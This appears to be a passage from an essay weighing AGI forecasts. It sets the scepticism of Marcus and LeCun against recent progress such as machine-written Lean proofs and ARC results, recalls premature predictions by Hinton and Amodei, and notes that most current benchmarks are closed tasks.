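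Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks handle unfamiliar cases badly and need to be combined with symbolic methods. The title of his 2022 article, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, looks badly timed, since GPT-4 came out a year later. His argument for combining methods looks stronger. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which an ordinary rule-following program checks every step. But the trained network came up with the proofs, which symbolic AI could never do at this level.

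Many researchers share some of these doubts. Another of Toner's readers cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers did not believe that current approaches would produce AGI. Someone who holds this view can still expect AGI soon if they think the missing ideas will come quickly.

Sceptics can also list recent forecasts that were too early. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years, but radiologists are still in demand. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true at Anthropic and some other companies, but his original forecast seemed to be about code in general.

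People who estimate how far away human-level AI is by counting unsolved problems repeat the veterans' mistake, because one method can provide many missing abilities at once, as training did. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the ARC puzzles that models mostly failed in 2025 and mostly solved in 2026.

LeCun and Marcus improve on "We are barely closer," which nobody could test, when they say why a particular method should fail at a particular task. People learn something when such a claim turns out to be false, as LeCun's claim about the table did.

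The optimists' evidence has a similar weakness. Symbolic programs improved for decades on closed tasks, where a program can check the answer, while their everyday competence did not improve. Most of the tests that show rapid progress today are also closed, because software has to grade them. The comparison is not exact, since one model now does well on thousands of different tasks and Deep Blue could only play chess. But the two research projects that Kirgis and colleagues set were open-ended and judged by experts, and on those the agents' excellent engineering was not enough.
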